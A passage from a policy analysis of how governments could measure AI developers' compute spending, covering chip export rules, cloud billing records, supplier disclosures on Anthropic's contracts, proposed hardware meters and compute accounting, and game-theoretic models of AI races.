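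The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the shipments are reported. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must report them every month, whereas Morrison Foerster says the exporter must.

These measures would do little to track the leading American developers, because many of their chips never leave the United States. The government could know the location of a chip in Malaysia but have no comparable record of the chips in Memphis or Indiana.

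### Old chips, smuggling and intermediaries

A registry that covered only new chips would miss the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 200,000, about as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2024. Governments could ask owners to register their existing chips, but owners with something to hide would have little reason to comply.

Smuggled chips would be among those missing. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each handled deals worth more than $100 million. At $40,000 a chip, $100 million buys 2,500 chips, very few compared with a leading developer's fleet. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports charges in March 2026 over chips worth billions of dollars, and each billion would buy 25,000 chips.

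Legal resale and leasing can also hide the user. Import records showed chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand in the mid-2020s, but data centres there were renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In a longer chain, a finance company might lease its chips to a neocloud, which rents them to a larger cloud company, which uses them for a developer. The finance company might never learn about the neocloud's rental. Even if every company kept accurate records of its own contract, an investigator would need all of the contracts to identify the developer.

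## Can cloud companies' records show what each developer spends?

Cloud companies bill OpenAI and Anthropic for compute, so their records show what each developer pays them. An auditor with access to every supplier's records could add up nearly all of the two developers' compute spending. Very little of this information is public, though, and suppliers' published figures show more about the smaller contracts than about the largest ones.

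### What a cloud company knows about a customer

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 H100 chips for 90 days at $3 an hour. The cloud company knows which legal entity signed the contract, which chips it reserved and how many hours they ran. It can measure the electricity they draw, about 73 megawatts at full load, and the volume of data moving between the chips and out to the internet. At the end it bills the developer $324 million for 108 million chip-hours.

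The cloud company normally can't see the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. A developer could have used the same 108 million hours for one final training run, hundreds of experiments or answering paying customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies could probably use technical data they can already obtain to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job used. To learn more detailed facts, such as what kind of data a developer trained on, the companies would need access to its code and data.

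Cloud records are better evidence of what a developer spent than of how much computing it did, because the same rental can supply different amounts of compute. At the H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers, the rental in the example could supply 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would get about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it used the chips at 30 per cent of that speed, and 0.8 × 10²⁶ at 20 per cent. The bill would be $324 million at either percentage, but a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the developer only at the higher one.

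### Four roles for cloud companies

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. They propose four roles for the cloud companies.

| Role | What the cloud company would do | Use in tracking spending |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect customers' models and data from theft and attack | Makes records harder to tamper with |
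| Record | Keep each customer's identity and compute use on file | Shows chip-hours and payments |
| Verify | Check customers' identities and what they declare about their work | Exposes false declarations |
| Enforce | Restrict compute for customers who break the rules | Needed only if there is a limit to enforce |

Record-keeping would take the least new work, because cloud companies already collect most of the information for billing. Verification is harder, because a cloud company can compare a declared number of chip-hours with its own logs but can't confirm what the chips were working on without looking inside the job. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which runs a job in a sealed part of the hardware, might eventually let a customer prove a particular fact about the job without revealing the rest. They say the technique needs more research first.

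Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have a conflict of interest in enforcement because they both invest in Anthropic and compete with it. They might overlook a violation to protect their investment, or cut off a rival too readily. It would be safer if a regulator decided when to restrict a developer's compute and the cloud company only carried out the decision.

Heim and colleagues would apply the scheme only to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so it would not affect ordinary cloud users. They acknowledge that developers might move to countries with looser rules, and that foreign governments might distrust American companies that report on their customers. To address this, they propose that other countries adopt the scheme too, which would take much longer than adopting an American rule.

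### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules require a seller to identify its customers and report some of them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such rules for American cloud companies, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting servers anonymously. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, cloud companies would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable AI model.

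The department published a draft covering both duties in January 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, the main basis for the duty to report AI training. The 2021 order survived, but the duty to identify customers can't bind anyone without a final rule. Part of the idea has since returned in the export rule of November 2026, under which some data centres are expected to know their customers.

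None of these measures would reveal what the leading American developers spend, because the 2024 draft covered only foreign customers and the export rule addresses access from China and certain other countries. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies also record domestic customers who use about as much compute as the most advanced models require.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the act's compute threshold and to document how much compute they used to train it. It doesn't require cloud companies to identify or report the customers who train such models. Heim and colleagues criticised the act in 2024 for lacking practical ways to catch violations, such as random inspections. Reports from cloud companies would give the Commission a way to check developers' figures.

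### What did Anthropic pay SpaceX per chip?

Without such rules, outsiders have to rely on what suppliers tell their investors. SpaceX disclosed the terms of its contract with Anthropic in its prospectus of May 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brings the capacity into service.

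One can try to work out a price per chip from this fee. SpaceX's first cluster, Colossus 1, has about 220,000 Nvidia chips, and an average month has 730 hours:

$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 × 730) = $7.78 per chip-hour.

That is more than three times the $2.35 that an H100 cost on a one-year contract in March 2026. But the calculation leaves out some of the chips. The clause covers Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the original deal to include newer GB200 chips in Colossus 2. The clause gives no number of chips for either cluster. If Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1, it must have paid an average price below $7.78.

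A contract between SpaceX and Google helps narrow the range because it gives both the fee and the number of chips. According to PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay SpaceX $920 Million Monthly for AI Compute*, Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia chips for that fee, or $11.46 per chip-hour. If Anthropic paid the same rate at Colossus 2, the number of chips it rented there depends on what it paid at Colossus 1.

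| Assumed price per chip-hour in Colossus 1 | Monthly cost of Colossus 1 ($ million) | Remainder for Colossus 2 ($ million) | Chips in Colossus 2 | Average price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | 377 | 873 | 104,000 | $5.28 |
| $5.00 | 803 | 447 | 53,000 | $6.26 |
| $7.78 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | $7.78 |

The same monthly fee could therefore have paid for anywhere from 220,000 to about 324,000 chips, and the newer chips are more than twice as fast.

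Google's rate looks high, but a remark by SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, supports it. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), he told investors in October that new equipment paid for itself in less than a year at current prices. A GB200 and its share of a data centre cost roughly $80,000 to $90,000, based on Epoch AI's estimate of capital costs. At $11.46 an hour, the GB200 would earn that back in ten or eleven months, before running costs.

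The $1.25 billion monthly fee was out of date within months, because Anthropic and SpaceX repeatedly amended their agreements, eventually raising it to $3.1 billion from December. Over the full contract, the original fee came to about $45 billion, compared with the latest maximum of $120.5 billion. Neither total is a reliable forecast, because either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027.

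### Customer B

SpaceX's quarterly reports show what customers paid. A buyer that SpaceX called "Customer B" provided 34.5 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* puts Customer B's second-quarter share at 19.5 per cent. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter.

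SpaceX's total revenue, from Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), turns these percentages into money.

| 2026 | SpaceX revenue ($ billion) | From Customer B ($ billion) | Anthropic's compute expense ($ billion) | Customer B's payments as a share of that expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 7.81 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 27% |
| July to September | 14.58 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 51% |

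Customer B's third-quarter payments almost exactly match what Anthropic spent on short-term compute. This could be a coincidence, but it supports Bloomberg's identification of Customer B as Anthropic and suggests that SpaceX supplied most of that compute. Bloomberg named Anthropic on 29 October, four days before Anthropic published its third-quarter results, so an outsider could have estimated half of Anthropic's compute bill without seeing its accounts.

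The method works only because SpaceX is small compared with Anthropic's other main suppliers. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Google's parent company and Amazon each take in more than $400 billion a year, so a customer would have to pay either of them over $40 billion a year to reach that threshold. Anthropic's total compute expense for the year to September 2026 was $21.7 billion.

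Suppliers also publish their backlog, the value of sales they have contracted but not yet delivered. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX's backlog from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter was $14.1 billion. But the Anthropic contract alone had a headline value of about $45 billion, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) puts Google's at $30 billion. SpaceX probably left out most of this $75 billion because the customers could cancel. A supplier's backlog can therefore be far smaller than what its customers expect to spend.

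### Attempts to add up the contracts

Several analysts tried to work out Anthropic's obligations before its prospectus appeared. Cape Fear Advisors found 999 filings with the US securities regulator that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, none of them by Anthropic itself. Most came from investment funds that held its shares, and only a few from suppliers.

The supplier filings were patchy. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, disclosed that Anthropic would lease about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky for 20 years. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt of a company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release but wrote only "a customer" in its filing. CoreWeave announced an agreement reportedly worth $6.8 billion that didn't appear in its filings. The largest contracts that Cape Fear Advisors knew of were with Google and Amazon,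 whose filings included them only in much bigger totals.

InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* added up Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and SpaceX to more than $145 billion. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation*, also counted $30 billion for Microsoft. Adding the Microsoft commitment and the CoreWeave agreement brings the total to about $182 billion. The seven main contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus add up to $637 billion.

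| Supplier | Public estimates by mid-August 2026 ($ billion) | October prospectus ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over 100 | 110 |
| SpaceX | up to 45 | up to 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 30 | 44.9 |
| CoreWeave | 6.8 | not among the seven |
| Google | no price | 114.5 |
| Broadcom | no price | 161.2 |
| Nscale and Lambda | not included | 85.9 |

Google and Broadcom account for $276 billion of the difference. Analysts knew about both relationships but had no contract prices to include. Another $100 billion comes from higher figures for Amazon, SpaceX and Microsoft, at least partly because Anthropic signed for more capacity after the estimates appeared. The analysts' figures for contracts with public prices were reasonable at the time, but their total was far too low because the missing contracts were so large.

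Regulators can narrow such gaps. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the securities regulator's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement as a material contract, meaning one important enough for investors to read in full. Such filings could show outsiders the missing prices and quantities, although companies often ask to black out commercially sensitive terms.

### From separate records to a total

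Even complete records from one cloud company would cover only part of a developer's spending. Anthropic uses software that assigns work to different chips across several clouds, as Forlini describes. OpenAI also has several suppliers. By October 2025 it had announced a $300 billion agreement with Oracle and deals with AMD and Nvidia, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). If the law required reports only on large contracts, a developer could avoid them by keeping each contract below the limit. To apply the limit to a customer's total instead, a single agency would need reports from all suppliers, with the same identifier for each customer.

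Developers are also starting to bypass cloud companies. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic leases chips and has partners house and run them in dedicated data centres. It owes $125.2 billion in rent over the five-year leases. The partner knows how much power the site uses and the leasing company knows which chips it supplied, but neither bills Anthropic for the compute it uses. Heim and colleagues count companies that supply their own computing power as compute providers, so under their proposal Anthropic would have to keep the records itself. An inspector could compare those records with the partner's electricity bills and the lease payments.

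Google and Meta present a similar problem, since their laboratories don't receive an ordinary bill. The parent company can charge its laboratory $1 billion or $3 billion for the same billion chip-hours. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal use too. The laboratory could report its chip-hours, and the agency could value them at one standard price for every developer.

Separate accounts for a company's AI division would help show what it spends on AI development, but only if the division does little else. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports capital expenditure of $12.7 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion for the company's AI division in 2025. But that division also includes the social network X and the chips it rents to competitors.

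Chip-hours would also reveal discounts. If two developers each pay $1 billion but one gets 400 million chip-hours and the other 500 million, the second pays 20 per cent less per hour. The records should also distinguish between hours reserved and hours used. A developer that reserves 100,000 chips and leaves 20,000 idle still pays for all of them, so the idle chips count towards its spending but not towards the computing it did.

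Adding up suppliers' revenue can count the same chips more than once. If Google used the chips it rents from SpaceX to serve Anthropic, both Google and SpaceX would record revenue from those chips. An agency could avoid this by counting only the payment from the developer whose work runs on the chips, but suppliers would need to disclose which of their customers resell compute.

Developers have good reasons to keep this information from one another. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers, which are also competitors, may learn about its compute needs and use that knowledge in their own planning. Publishing every contract would give all its rivals the same advantage. A regulator could instead collect detailed reports in confidence and publish each developer's annual total. Anthropic already discloses its total compute expense every quarter, so an annual figure would reveal little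 more about its plans.

### When a supplier is also an investor

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2025. It added $5 billion in April 2026 and may invest another $20 billion if Anthropic meets commercial targets, according to Buntz. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. Amazon's investments could therefore fund as much as a third of that spending.

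A developer's spending includes the compute it buys with a cloud company's investment. Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic uses the money to rent $10 billion worth of chips from Amazon. The cash has returned to Amazon, but Anthropic has used the chips and its other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Anthropic has spent $10 billion, and subtracting Amazon's investment would wrongly reduce that figure to zero.

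Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom separates the expense from the cash even further. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic may cover its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom. If Anthropic covers a $1 billion payment this way, it owes Broadcom $1 billion plus interest, normally at 9 per cent a year. Tracking only cash would miss the payment, so expenses are the better measure of spending when suppliers also lend to their customers.

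Expenses can also be misleading if the investment affects the price of compute. A supplier might pay $2 billion too much for a developer's shares and recover it by charging $10 billion for compute that normally costs $8 billion. The developer's accounts would then overstate its compute costs by a quarter. Comparing the developer's price per chip-hour with what unrelated customers pay could reveal this, if the contracts cover similar chips and periods.

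Circular investment also makes it harder to tell how much of a developer's spending its customers are paying for. About 9 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. Observer reports that in November 2026, Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The amount is more than Anthropic's compute expense for the year to September.

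## Can meters inside data centres tell research from serving customers?

Meters can measure roughly how much work a data centre does, but no existing meter can reliably show outsiders how much of that work is research. Anthropic, for example, runs all its chips as one shared pool, so a chip that serves customers in the morning may be training a new model by the afternoon. Anthropic's accounts give only a minimum for research and internal use combined.

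Most of the proposed meters come from researchers working on a harder problem, how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Their designs assume that the developer may lie and that the inspector mustn't learn its secrets. An auditor measuring a cooperative company's spending could start with the company's own records of which team ran which job. Meters matter more when a company has a reason to falsify those records, such as a legal cap on its research compute.

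### Classifying work by how the chips behave

The simplest method is to infer the type of work from outside signals. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and draw high, steady power. The number of customer requests rises and falls during the day, and each request needs only a few chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips' arithmetic units were. The test separated training from other computing in general, and the computer's users weren't trying to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested such software against users who are.

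Even a small error rate can distort the result. Suppose the software mislabels 5 per cent of training as inference and 5 per cent of inference as training. If training takes up 60 per cent of chip-hours, the software reports 59 per cent, because the errors nearly cancel. If training takes up only 10 per cent, it reports 14 per cent. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it, but the rate may change whenever the developer changes its software.

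Nvidia's H100 already has built-in counters for operations, memory use, data traffic and power, which engineers use to find faults. The chip's owner can access them through the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest form of metering against a dishonest owner, but useful for national regulation when cloud companies cooperate.

Classification also shows only what type of work the chips were doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider it too coarse for checking rules that allow some kinds of training and prohibit others. To check such rules, an inspector has to know which model the chips were running.

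### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using a model's weights, another word for its parameters, as evidence of what a chip has been doing. The procedure has four steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the copy. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores the hash or sends it to the inspector.
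2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data in the order the model saw it, the settings and the weights at regular intervals.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, examines them for tampering and collects their hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and the training record that led to them. The inspector then re-runs a few short stretches of the training to check that the weights come out almost the same.

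The method works because a model's weights depend on its whole training history, and a different history is extremely unlikely to produce the same weights. Re-running the training reproduces the weights only approximately, because chips introduce small random differences. The re-run takes place on a small, isolated group of computers that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets.

Shavit also calculated how many chips an inspector would need to examine. A training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy about 4,000 H100s. A chip chosen at random from a fleet of 100,000 would therefore have a 4 per cent chance of having taken part. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one in a month. Inspecting about 60 chips a year would then give a 90 per cent chance of finding one that holds evidence of the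 run.

Smaller runs are much harder to find. To find a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspector would have to examine about 3,000 of the 100,000 chips each year. The search therefore works better for large final training runs than for the many experiments that make up most research compute.

Snapshots could still be used to estimate how much of the chips' time goes to research, because the chips take them at random times, which makes them a random sample of the fleet's work. If 600 out of 1,000 snapshots came from training, then training took up about 60 per cent of the chips' time, give or take three percentage points. Experiments would count too, because under Shavit's proposal the developer must match every sampled snapshot to a record, however small the run.

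But a snapshot can't show who is using a finished model. Claude's weights, for example, are the same whether a customer or an Anthropic researcher is using it.

Developers might also be able to fake a training record. Shavit's procedure builds on proof-of-learning, a 2021 technique for showing that someone trained a model, but researchers later found ways to fool the original version. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. That defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it learns, and Shavit leaves that problem unsolved.

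The checks also cost money. Chips have to pause, the developer has to store many copies of the weights, which may take up terabytes each, and the inspector needs computers for the re-running. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1 per cent increase in training costs far more readily than a 20 per cent increase.

### A sealed unit beside the chip

Regulators could require a separate device to monitor the chip instead of relying on the chip's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part report, call their version a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. In their design, a "guarantee processor" monitors how the chip is used and checks that use against an agreed rule, while a secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering.

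Suppose the rule limits a group of chips to 10²⁵ FLOP of training per month. The guarantee processors would monitor the work, add up the operations across the group and sign a statement that the developer had kept to the limit. The inspector would see the signed statement but not the model or its data. Governments or other agreed parties could later approve new rules without replacing the hardware.

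The enclosure can either show visible damage or permanently disable the chip when someone opens it. Visible damage is enough for checking what a developer has already done. Disabling the chip would be necessary if the developer had to guarantee its own future behaviour, such as staying under a cap.

The best place for the guarantee processor may be the network interface controller, the part that connects a chip to others. From there it could control the data entering and leaving the chip, so the inspector wouldn't need to trust the chip. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest the system should add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to a developer's costs in typical cases, or 5 per cent if regulations require it.

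A simpler proposal is to build a usage allowance into the chip, which runs down as the chip works and needs official approval to renew. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The allowance would measure how much computing the chip does, but not what the computing is for.

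A guarantee processor could examine the work more closely, but someone would still have to define research by features the device can detect. For example, a rule might count all inference as research unless the request came from a registered customer account. The inspector would then have to check that those accounts belonged to real customers.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

Rival governments may each suspect the other of hiding something in guarantee processors. To avoid this, they could use simple devices that copy the data passing between servers in existing data centres. The developer would store the copied data, and the devices would send the inspector only hashes of it.

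Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes at random. The developer would load the matching data into a secure computer inside its own building, and software there would check it and release only a short result. Each side would use its own processors, and the two sides would compare results. Both would need to trust only simple optical parts, such as the splitter that copies the light in a cable, and these are much easier to inspect than a chip.

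This design is better suited to measuring research than the others, because the traffic can include the text going into and out of a model. An auditor could see that a request came from a researcher testing a new training method, even if the chips behaved exactly as they would for a customer. The auditor could also re-examine old records with better software.

That same detail makes the records sensitive, since they would contain customers' conversations and the company's research. Guards or cameras would have to protect the equipment, and developers would have to store a lot of data or be able to recreate it. The design, which has not yet been built, also assumes that inspectors already know where all the data centres are.

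Another idea is to reserve some chips for inference and prove that they do nothing else. An inspector would fill the chips' spare memory with data, then keep asking questions that a chip could answer quickly only if the data was still there. That would leave little room for the extra numbers a chip has to store during training. Whether this would work on an H100 is still unknown.

### Do the declared uses add up?

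Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into two parts. The inspector first checks that the developer's declared uses are true by re-running a random selection of them. The inspector repeats the training between two saved versions of a model, or, for inference, gives the model some of the same prompts again. If 1 per cent of the declared uses were false and re-running always exposed them, a random sample of 300 would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

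Even if every declaration is true, the developer may have left something out. The second step is therefore compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses add up to what the chips could have done. For each declared use, the inspector calculates

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the difficult part. Baker and colleagues cite values from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of top speed, depending on the chip, the software and the type of work.

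Suppose an inspector is checking a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which has a capacity of 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. Electricity meters show that the chips were idle for 9 million of those chip-hours. The developer declares training that would have taken 14.4 million chip-hours at top speed and inference that would have taken 3.6 million. The inspector thinks training ran at about 40 per cent of top speed and inference at about 20 per cent, but isn't sure of either.

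| Million chip-hours | Low utilisation (36% and 16%) | Best estimate (40% and 20%) | High utilisation (45% and 24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Declared inference | 22.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Idle | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unexplained | 0.5 | 9 | 16 |
| Capacity | 72 | 72 | 72 |

The best estimate leaves 9 million chip-hours unexplained. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. But if the developer's software was less efficient than the inspector assumed, almost no chip-hours are unexplained.

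This uncertainty sets the smallest hidden use that the inspector could be sure to detect. The declared work needed 62.5 million chip-hours at low utilisation but 47 million at high utilisation. An efficient developer could therefore secretly use the difference of 15.5 million chip-hours, or 22 per cent of the cluster's capacity, and blame inefficient software. If the inspector assumed high utilisation to close this gap, an honest but inefficient developer would look guilty.

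Better estimates of utilisation would shrink the gap. If the inspector knew both figures to within 2 per cent either way, the developer could hide only about 2.2 million chip-hours, or 3 per cent of capacity. Even so, 3 per cent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 52,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's low estimate of 40,000 for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. Greater precision may be hard to achieve, because Meta found that the training speed of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day.

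Estimating an honest developer's spending is easier than finding hidden work. In the example, the best estimate is that training accounts for 67 per cent of the explained chip-hours. The share stays between 59 and 73 per cent even if the errors in the two utilisation figures go in opposite directions.

Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to do the accounting. One is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But chips often repeat calculations during training because that can be faster than fetching a stored result. Suppose the power readings imply 100 units of work and the declared training needs 80. The other 20 units are accounted for if the chips repeated a quarter of the necessary work, but unexplained if they repeated nothing. The inspector could settle this by limiting how much repetition a developer may claim.

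The other way is to compare the chips' detailed pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared work. An inspector could combine this with the utilisation estimate, because a software change that made the chips more efficient might also change the pattern. Nobody yet knows how easily a developer could imitate an expected pattern while doing other work.

### Why research can look like serving customers

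Research includes so much inference that even a meter that perfectly separated training from inference would mismeasure research spending. Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours in a month, 65 million of them for research. Counting all inference as serving customers would misclassify the inference within those 65 million.

| Activity | Million chip-hours | How the chips behave | Which model they run |
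|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models' weights | 25 | Training | Unreleased |
| Producing answers for reinforcement learning | 20 | Inference | Unreleased |
| Writing synthetic data | 10 | Inference | Released |
| Helping the company's researchers | 10 | Inference | Released |
| Serving customers | 35 | Inference | Released |

An auditor who looks only at the chips' behaviour would count 25 million chip-hours as research. With snapshots of the weights, the auditor could add the 20 million used on models that customers can't use, for a total of 45 million. To find the remaining 20 million chip-hours of research, the auditor has to know who made each request and why.

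Billing records could help separate research from serving customers. If the chips produced 100 trillion words or parts of words in a month and customers paid for 60 trillion, then free users and the company itself received the other 40 trillion. Account records could separate those two groups, but they may not separate research from the company's other work, because the same coding agent may build a research tool and then fix the payroll system.

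Some computing serves both customers and research. If a developer later trains a model on its conversations with customers, the chip-hours that produced those conversations also contributed to research. An accounting standard would need a rule for classifying those hours, because a more accurate meter couldn't determine which category they belong in.

Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. A cap on training alone would also give developers a reason to rely more on methods that look like inference.

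### How soon could the meters be ready?

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring and controlling AI hardware. Methods rated "requires R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspections | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now as a rough measure; near-term for identifying AI work |
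| Classification of work | Deployable now if users cooperate; near-term if they don't |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Checking training records | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

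Petrie and Aarne give a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for guarantee processors built into new chips. They allow one to four years to add the processors to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development. Replacement would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would stay useful for longer.

Equipment added to existing chips could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. But Baker and colleagues think that keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

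Some of the underlying technology already exists. The H100 supports confidential computing, which isolates a job inside the hardware, and the UK AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. But Ansari reports that the versions for AI chips don't yet support jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

The security of such features is also doubtful. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies in 2024, according to Intel figures that Baker and colleagues cite. Owners have physical access to their chips for years, and manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip.

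Measuring a company's spending requires less security than checking compliance with a treaty. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid rules to tamper mainly with software, whereas a government could alter the chips during manufacture. A national regulator could therefore start with billing records, inspections and the counters already in the chips, and leave treaty checks until the meters are more secure.

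Employees could help too, because they often know what a computing job was for. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini models. A programme that lets staff report false declarations confidentially and protects them from retaliation would need little new technology. It would work less well if the company limited the hidden research to a small, loyal group, or if AI agents took over more of the work.

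## Would rivals slow down if their spending were visible or capped?

Publishing what each developer spends would probably not slow the race by itself, because it wouldn't show rivals that a developer had stopped. A cap could slow the race if it were tight and applied to everyone, but a loose cap can raise total spending. These conclusions come from theory, because nobody has capped an AI developer's spending.

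### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) makes the best-known argument against openness. In its model, each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

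The danger also depends on enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of one, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of one and a µ of 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

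Letting teams see each other's capabilities raises the average risk because it makes close races much more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so a strong team is careful. A leader that can also see its rival's capability has to allow for the rival dropping all precautions. If the leader's capability is 1.9 and the rival's is 1.8, the leader can't set its safety level above 0.1 without risking losing the race.

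| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0% |

Openness can also reduce the risk when the teams are less hostile. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they also know each other's. The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, an enmity of one and a µ of 2, the risk is 60 per cent when teams have no information and about 67 per cent when they know their own capability, whether or not they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

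### When luck helps decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is decisiveness.

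When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut back on safety. Close races are less dangerous when luck matters more, because dropping precautions does less to improve a state's chances of winning. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

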